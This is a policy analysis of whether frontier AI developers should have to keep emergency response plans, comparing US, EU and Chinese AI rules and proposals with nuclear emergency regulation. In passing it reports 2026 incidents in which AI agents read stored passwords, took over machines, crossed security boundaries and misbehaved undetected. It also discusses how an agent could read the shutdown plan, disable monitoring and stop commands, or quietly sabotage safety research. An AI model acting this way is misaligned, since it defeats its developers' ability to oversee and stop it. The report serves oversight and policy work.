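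Chinese regulators review some models before release. Providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment. They have to show, for example, that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. Neither requirement tests whether the provider could stop a model that had escaped.

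Chinese authorities can also act quickly without a dedicated AI law. Early in 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete important emails or production data. Both were precautions aimed at the agent's users, so they give little evidence of how officials would handle a system that resisted being stopped.

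Zhang and colleagues see China, the EU and the American states converging on published safety frameworks, and recommend that China make them compulsory. They say they care more about preventing incidents than responding to them, so their evidence of convergence is mostly about prevention. For response, they offer proposals, such as having computing providers cut off an escaped AI system and vetting outside experts in advance.

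### The FRONTIER Act and "imminent catastrophic risk"

A bill in the US Congress would go further than the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text of 22 July, counts the theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define loss of control, so developers could still disagree about when the 72 hours begin.

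The bill's wording on incident response is almost the same as the state laws', but a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every part of a framework. The official could require drills or tools, though the bill doesn't mention either. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body to assess them at least every six months. The body would judge whether their risk management was adequate, and could find fault with a plan even if the company had followed it perfectly.

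The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including training and internal use, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
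3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only by making a new finding each time.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill's procedure is more precise than its key term, "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. Read literally, these definitions cover any model that poses such a risk today, even if the harm is years away. But the word "imminent" suggests that the harm itself must be close. The secretary would have to choose between these readings, and courts could not review the choice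 before a final order, except on constitutional claims.

An order would work best against a dangerous model still on its developer's machines. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a thief running a stolen copy, and probably not a cloud provider unknowingly hosting an escaped system. The bill also relies on the company being able to stop its system when told to but, like the British shutdown amendment discussed earlier, does not require the company to demonstrate this in advance.

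The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In 2026, the government used export control law to restrict Anthropic's models over fears about hacking. Under the bill, officials could not use that law in such a case if the feared hacking amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk.

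It would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Because of the word "new", it is open to dispute whether existing state laws would remain in force. States could perhaps still require drills, which are not on the list, but they could not have outsiders grade how well a developer managed catastrophic risk or require developers to get safety approval before operating.

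### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Under the accord, an auditor could examine a company's response plan, but the government could not penalise a company whose plan failed.

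### Comparison with nuclear emergency rules

In the table, "empty" means that the law or bill has no such requirement. "None described" means that Zhang and colleagues mention none in their summary, though the full EU and Chinese documents may contain more detail.

| | Plan approved before operation | Defined emergency levels | Graded exercises | Stored equipment | Tested cooperation with outside agencies |
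|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rules | Yes | Four classes | Every two years | Yes | Yes, in joint exercises |
| California, SB 53 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A framework before release, but no approval described | Tiers of model capability only | None described | None described | None described |
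| China's guidelines and national plan | A review of some models, but no approval of emergency plans described | Four severity levels | None described | None described | None described |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

All 15 cells for the three state laws are empty. New York's disclosure statement and Illinois' yearly audit come closest to filling one, but neither involves approving an emergency plan. The five cells for the FRONTIER Act are also empty, although the under secretary could fill some of them by regulation. China's severity levels are the only AI entry that clearly matches a nuclear element.

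## Whether frontier AI developers should have to keep such plans

The empty cells in that table matter only if AI developers ought to do what reactor operators do. The argument for a legal duty rests on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Severe AI incidents are plausible.
2. A faster response would reduce the harm they do.
3. Developers left to themselves will prepare too little, because other people would bear much of the harm.
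4. A rule can give developers a real ability to respond, and not just a document.

### Testing the premises

The evidence that severe incidents are plausible has grown quickly. When Ortega proposed an incident regime in 2025, he thought publicly available AI systems probably posed no threat to national security. He argued for preparing anyway, because OpenAI had rated the dangerous capabilities of one leading model "low" in August 2024 and those of another "medium" about seven months later. In 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at the highest level for cybersecurity, though it had changed its scale by then, so this rating isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

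No AI incident has yet met the definition of loss of control, and nobody has publicly documented an intruder stealing a frontier model's weights, which weakens the case for requiring plans. But severe events often have no track record until one happens, and the NRC requires emergency plans without waiting for a precise estimate of how likely a meltdown is. The probability still matters, as the cost example at the start of this report showed, so weak evidence supports a cheap requirement better than an expensive one.

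Ortega collected response times from other dangerous industries. The US aviation authority closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. Soviet officials took about 36 hours to evacuate the town nearest Chernobyl. These cases show how widely response times vary, but not how much harm a quicker response would have prevented. OpenAI's experience on 19 July 2026 is more direct evidence of this, because agents read stored passwords and took over a machine while staff were still working out what an alert meant.

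The main objection to requiring such plans also comes from the incidents of 2026, in which most of the lost time passed before anybody noticed a problem. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents within an hour of an alert, but they had already been misbehaving for at least two days. A rule that set a deadline only for responding to alerts would not address most of the delay, so a useful rule must also cover detection.

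Some evidence counts against the claim that developers will prepare too little. No law made OpenAI adopt its costly new monitoring, and the nuclear industry proposed its portable equipment before the NRC ordered it. But each step followed an accident, and a company can drop whatever it has adopted voluntarily. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that would stop developers from weakening their safety commitments whenever they choose.

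Making developers pay for the damage they cause could give them a reason to prepare even without a detailed rule. Nuclear liability law often makes the operator responsible, limits how much it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. An insurer might require drills before selling a policy. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

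The best evidence that a rule can create real capability is the portable equipment that American nuclear plants bought after the NRC's 2012 order. Inspectors can count the pumps and time the crews, though no severe accident has tested the equipment since. BP's regulator approved a useless oil spill plan whose claims about recovery nobody had tested, while the NRC required equipment and strategies that its staff could check. A rule is likely to produce real capability if an inspector can see or time what it requires, and much less likely to if it requires only a description.

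### Where the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups. Three cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rival states, and international institutions. The fourth and newest covers domestic safety regulation, with lessons on risk management, oversight, liability and incident reporting.

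Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. This difference is a serious problem for an AI arms control treaty, but it matters less to whether a company can shut down its own machines.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be valuable even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which approaches will fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She adds that these uses don't require the fields to be as similar as they would have to be to copy a policy from one to the other. A legal duty modelled on reactor rules would copy a policy, so each difference has to be examined separately.

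A nuclear reactor stays where it is, so planners can draw a ten-mile zone around it and rehearse with the counties inside. A copy of a model can run anywhere, and Hatz reports that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. But until a model escapes or a thief copies it, it sits in known buildings, and responders can do the most during that time. The comparison with reactors therefore supports duties inside the company, such as being able to cut connections and stop every run. It is much less useful for planning outside the company, where the developer doesn't know which hospital or power company will need help.

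According to the NRC definition quoted in Power Magazine, reactor designers did not fully consider beyond-design-basis events because they judged them too unlikely. The designers had at least thought of those events, whereas AI developers may face failures that nobody has imagined. AI developers also can't calculate how long they have to respond, while nuclear engineers can do so from the heat of a reactor core.

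**Pace of change.** A reactor runs for decades, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. An exercise every two years could test arrangements for models that the company no longer uses. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest addressing this problem by supervising developers as whole companies. They think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. US regulators supervise many financial firms as whole companies because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, they approve medicines one product at a time because drug development is slow and its process changes little from year to year.

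Most of a response plan covers the company as a whole rather than any one model. The duty officer, the authority to disconnect servers and the contacts at cloud providers can stay the same when the developer introduces a new model. It would still need to repeat its drills after a major change, such as giving agents access to a second cloud provider.

Unlike a flood, an AI system might learn the response plan, either by reading it on the company's network or from a published copy in its training data. Reactor operators have some experience of intelligent opponents, since their exercises must include an armed attack. A safeguard against such an opponent should work even if the opponent knows about it. A switch that physically disconnects a cable meets this test, but a secret monitoring account does not. Developers could publish what they can do in an incident and how quickly, and keep the passwords,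 decoys and detailed procedures offline.

A rule requiring response plans can allow for models that change quickly and for AI systems that might read the plan. Escaped copies of a model and failures nobody imagined are harder to deal with, because they limit what any plan can achieve.

### Planning by function when the cause is unknown

Nuclear planners partly avoided the problem of unknown causes by preparing for the loss of electrical power, whatever caused it. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend that AI developers start in a similar way, by listing the essential safety activities, or functions, and the result each must achieve. Ee and colleagues argue that this protects against both known and unknown threats, even as the technology changes.

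For an AI emergency, the functions might include knowing which systems are running, stopping them, keeping the model weights inside the company, and communicating without using a network that may be compromised. A command that stops every run of a model is useful whether an agent got out through a software flaw, a stolen password or a researcher's mistake, so responders can use it before they know the cause.

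Ee and colleagues acknowledge that, with this method, it can be hard to decide which activities come first or to judge whether the list covers the threats. Another limit is that a list of functions doesn't show how fast each one has to work, because nobody knows how long the developer will have to respond.

Several functions may also fail together. Ee and colleagues describe how an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of them, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up defeated two more, so a single switch prevented an explosion. Ee and colleagues use the case to argue for many layers of protection, but layers protect much less if one event can remove most of them, as happened at Goldsboro. An agent with administrator access might disable the monitoring,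 the stop command and the company's chat service at once, so each function needs a back-up that doesn't depend on the same accounts.

Planning by function does little to address a system that causes harm while everything appears to work. If a model quietly puts errors into safety research, no function fails, so nobody calls the duty officer. This kind of planning also can't help the developer control a stolen copy, because the thief doesn't use the developer's machines. Ee and colleagues therefore recommend two further methods, one that follows each stage of a model's development and one that studies how attackers operate.

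### False reassurance and weaker prevention

The objection that a compulsory plan would reassure people without protecting them comes mainly from Clarke's work on emergency plans for unprecedented events. Graded exercises reduce that danger because they can produce an embarrassing result. But a company could still pass a test of cancelling passwords and let the public believe that it could also recover an escaped AI system. Regulators could require companies to publish what each exercise did not test.

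A related worry is that developers would take more risks if they had a good response plan. The nearest support comes from a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes. In that model, spending on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result is theoretical and concerns safety spending in general, not emergency plans. But if a plan halves the damage from each incident and the developer then runs tests that are twice as likely to cause one, the expected damage stays the same.

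The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not normally count the benefit of emergency planning when it calculates how likely an accident is, so an operator can't easily use a good evacuation plan to justify a weaker reactor. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to consider the response plan when it judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Managers might still feel safer because they have a plan, but they couldn't use it to argue for weaker safeguards.

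### Rules that come too early

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about rules based on the properties of particular models. Their example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. Both models performed better by using more computing on each answer. The smaller one outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

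They also object to making dangerous behaviour the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for it. Drills could create the same problem. If a regulator fined a company for every fault a drill revealed, the company would hold easy drills. Penalising the company for leaving a known fault unrepaired would be better.

The NRC's majority raised another version of this objection in 2019, arguing that fixed training requirements could discourage operators from finding better methods. Lawmakers can address much of this concern by specifying the result and letting developers choose the method. A requirement such as "Stop every run of a named model within 30 minutes, at any hour" would still make sense after the software changed, because it doesn't name the software.

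ARI would have the regulator update its standards on a fixed cycle. The regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the public stayed at least as safe. This would prevent companies from weakening the standards through lobbying. It could also make a mistaken rule hard to repeal, because officials would have to show that removing it would do no harm. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

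### Cost and smaller firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that a badly drawn rule would burden start-ups and concentrate the market in a few large companies. They suggest applying frontier regulation only to companies that spend more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They take no position on what those companies should have to do.

The cost of the nuclear equipment gives a rough idea of the burden. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) gives a figure of $110,000 a site, but this leaves out what plants had already spent to comply with earlier orders. The commission's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016) estimated that the average site spent about $29 million at the start, including about $24 million for the order on portable equipment, and about $170,000 a year afterwards. The total for the industry and the regulator was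 about $1.9 billion, or very roughly $19 million for each of about 100 reactors.

The table compares the cost for an average site with three levels of AI spending. These levels are thresholds from proposals, not figures from any company's accounts, and a leading developer may spend far more.

| Yearly AI spending | Source of the figure | $29 million in the first year | $170,000 in each later year |
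|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, on training | ARI's lower limit | 29% | 0.17% |
| $1 billion, on research and development | Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested trigger | 2.9% | 0.017% |
| $3.3 billion, on all AI | The FRONTIER Act's limit for outside assessment, averaged over three years | 0.9% | 0.005% |

The same plan would be a minor expense for a company at the highest of these levels and a major one for a company at the lowest. This is a good argument for a high spending threshold, or for letting smaller developers share staff and equipment.

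The comparison has several weaknesses. Nuclear sites already had emergency staff, simulators and an approved plan before they bought the extra equipment, so the $29 million does not include the cost of those. It is also an average across plants that differed widely, some with batteries that lasted two hours and others with batteries that lasted eight. The industry's figure of more than $4 billion is about twice the official one. Finally, the comparison is between a single nuclear site and a whole company, and one AI developer may use many data centres.

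The largest difference is probably in running costs, because pumps can be stored for years, while an AI developer has to keep paying for staff and up-to-date computers. If a hypothetical developer staffed three emergency posts around the clock with 15 people, at $500,000 each per year, and reserved 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each, the staff would cost $7.5 million a year and the processors about $17.5 million. Together, they would take about 2.5 per cent of a $1 billion annual budget, not counting the cost of any research that drills interrupted.

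These figures show what a company could afford, but not whether the spending is worthwhile. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission never had to show that its equipment order was worth the expense, because it judged the equipment necessary for adequate protection.

Saving money on the final part of a plan may also be poor value. In 2016, NRC staff estimated that a stricter rule would cost the average site a further $1.7 million, about 6 per cent of what it had already spent on equipment and related measures, although some sites would have paid much more. The rule they assessed included protecting the equipment against updated flood and earthquake hazards, a requirement the commissioners later dropped.

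### Foreign developers and open weights

A national law can't make a foreign company hold drills unless that company does business in the country. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a US law would cover a large share of leading developers but not all of them. A strict law could also put those firms at a disadvantage. Judging by the cost estimates, delay would probably hurt them more than the price of a response team.

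Open-weight models are harder to cover, because a developer cannot recall the copies once it has published the weights. Ortega leaves these models for later research, but suggests that the website hosting a model might have to report incidents. If the law covered only models that a company runs itself, companies could avoid the duty by releasing their weights. If it instead covered companies that spend above a set amount, it would at least apply while they were training and testing a model. It could also require them to prepare warnings and help likely targets strengthen their defences before release.

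Despite these gaps, there is still a case for requiring plans, because an incident at a covered company can do great harm. But the gaps mean a government can't rely on developers' plans alone.

### Forms that a duty could take

| Form | What it would establish | Main weakness | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | What the company says it would do | Nobody has to test it | California's SB 53 |
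| Audited plan with graded exercises | Whether staff can complete chosen tasks in time | An easy scenario proves little | Reactor exercises every two years |
| Approval before training or release | Whether the company met a standard before creating the risk | It can delay work, and officials may approve a paper plan | A reactor's operating licence |
| Jointly funded response pool | Whether scarce staff and equipment exist | Help may arrive too late, or several members may need it at once | The nuclear industry's SAFER centres |
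| Capacity held by government | Whether anyone can act if the developer can't or won't | Officials may not know the developer's systems | Federal cyber response teams |

Requiring audited plans with graded exercises strikes the best balance between benefit and burden. The exercises directly test whether a company can respond to an incident, and they don't require a regulator to predict what the next model will do. The grader has to be independent of the company and choose scenarios that could make the plan fail.

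If a government also wants to approve plans in advance, approval before a model's release would come too late for some incidents. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage in July 2026. Approval before training would cover such a model, but officials would have to judge it before it existed. They could instead approve the company's response arrangements once and check them regularly, much as they supervise a bank.

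A shared pool suits specialists whom each company would rarely need. The AI industry has far fewer companies than the nuclear industry to share the cost, though each is much richer than a typical power plant. A pool can't respond fast enough to stop a theft that takes ten minutes, so every developer would still need its own staff and automatic controls.

Government capacity is the only form in the table that would still work if a foreign developer refused to help or if the model's weights were already public. A government team could warn hospitals, coordinate cloud providers and defend public networks. The team would depend on developers for knowledge of their systems, which is one reason for it to join the developers' exercises.

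### Ortega's incident regime

Ortega's proposal combines a duty on companies with a role for government. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident.

For example, a developer might claim that its safeguards prevent criminals from using a model in cyberattacks. It then finds that somebody has got round them to write deceptive emails to staff of an electricity grid. The event contradicts the claim, so the developer must report it, even if the grid is still running. In Ortega's invented timeline:

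1. The developer telephones the government agency six hours after the discovery. The limit is 24 hours.
2. The agency warns the grid company and coordinates containment.
3. About 20 days later, with the danger over, the agency investigates the cause, using the developer's records and access to the model.
4. The agency requires every relevant developer to test for the same weakness.

This definition has an advantage over one based on deaths or damage because the developer does much of the difficult thinking before an emergency, and near misses count. Nuclear plants already report near misses. In 2024 one operator notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a back-up containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown.

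The definition also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event can't contradict a claim the company never made. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and require certain broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

His 24-hour limit is a compromise between early warning and the time a developer needs to understand what has happened. It matches the rule for laboratories that let a genetically engineered organism escape, but the NRC requires notice of some nuclear events within an hour. AI rules could set a one-hour limit for theft in progress or an agent loose on outside networks, and keep the 24-hour limit for less urgent events.

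The larger gap is that the regime covers only models released to the public, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. He leaves open whether the agency would have the technical skill to investigate, and he doesn't require drills. Without trained staff at both the developers and the agency, the regime would speed up reporting but not necessarily containment.

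### ARI's blueprint of August 2026

ARI focuses on standards and inspection. Its blueprint would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Each developer's safety framework would have to meet federal minimum standards in five areas, one of which includes loss of control.

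Government examiners would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. ARI models this on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Private inspectors might later take over some of the compliance checks, but only the government could decide whether a framework was adequate. Developers would pay the private inspectors through a fund run by the regulator, which would make it harder for a company to buy a favourable report.

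Senior officials could also order a company to halt dangerous work or withdraw a model. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI's proposal would require developers to report safety incidents promptly and to state in their frameworks when they would act and when they would notify the authorities. It would not require drills, stored tools or a maximum time for stopping a system, so an emergency order would depend on a developer's untested ability to carry it out. The regulator could add these requirements to the federal standards, and its examiners would be well placed to run an unannounced drill.

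ARI's blueprint would require each framework to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. This requirement might have made a difference before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's framework had promised to stop any run in which agents crossed a security boundary, the responders who let the run continue on 27 June would have broken a binding commitment, and an examiner could have discovered this from the incident record. Only a drill could have shown beforehand whether they could stop every copy of the model.
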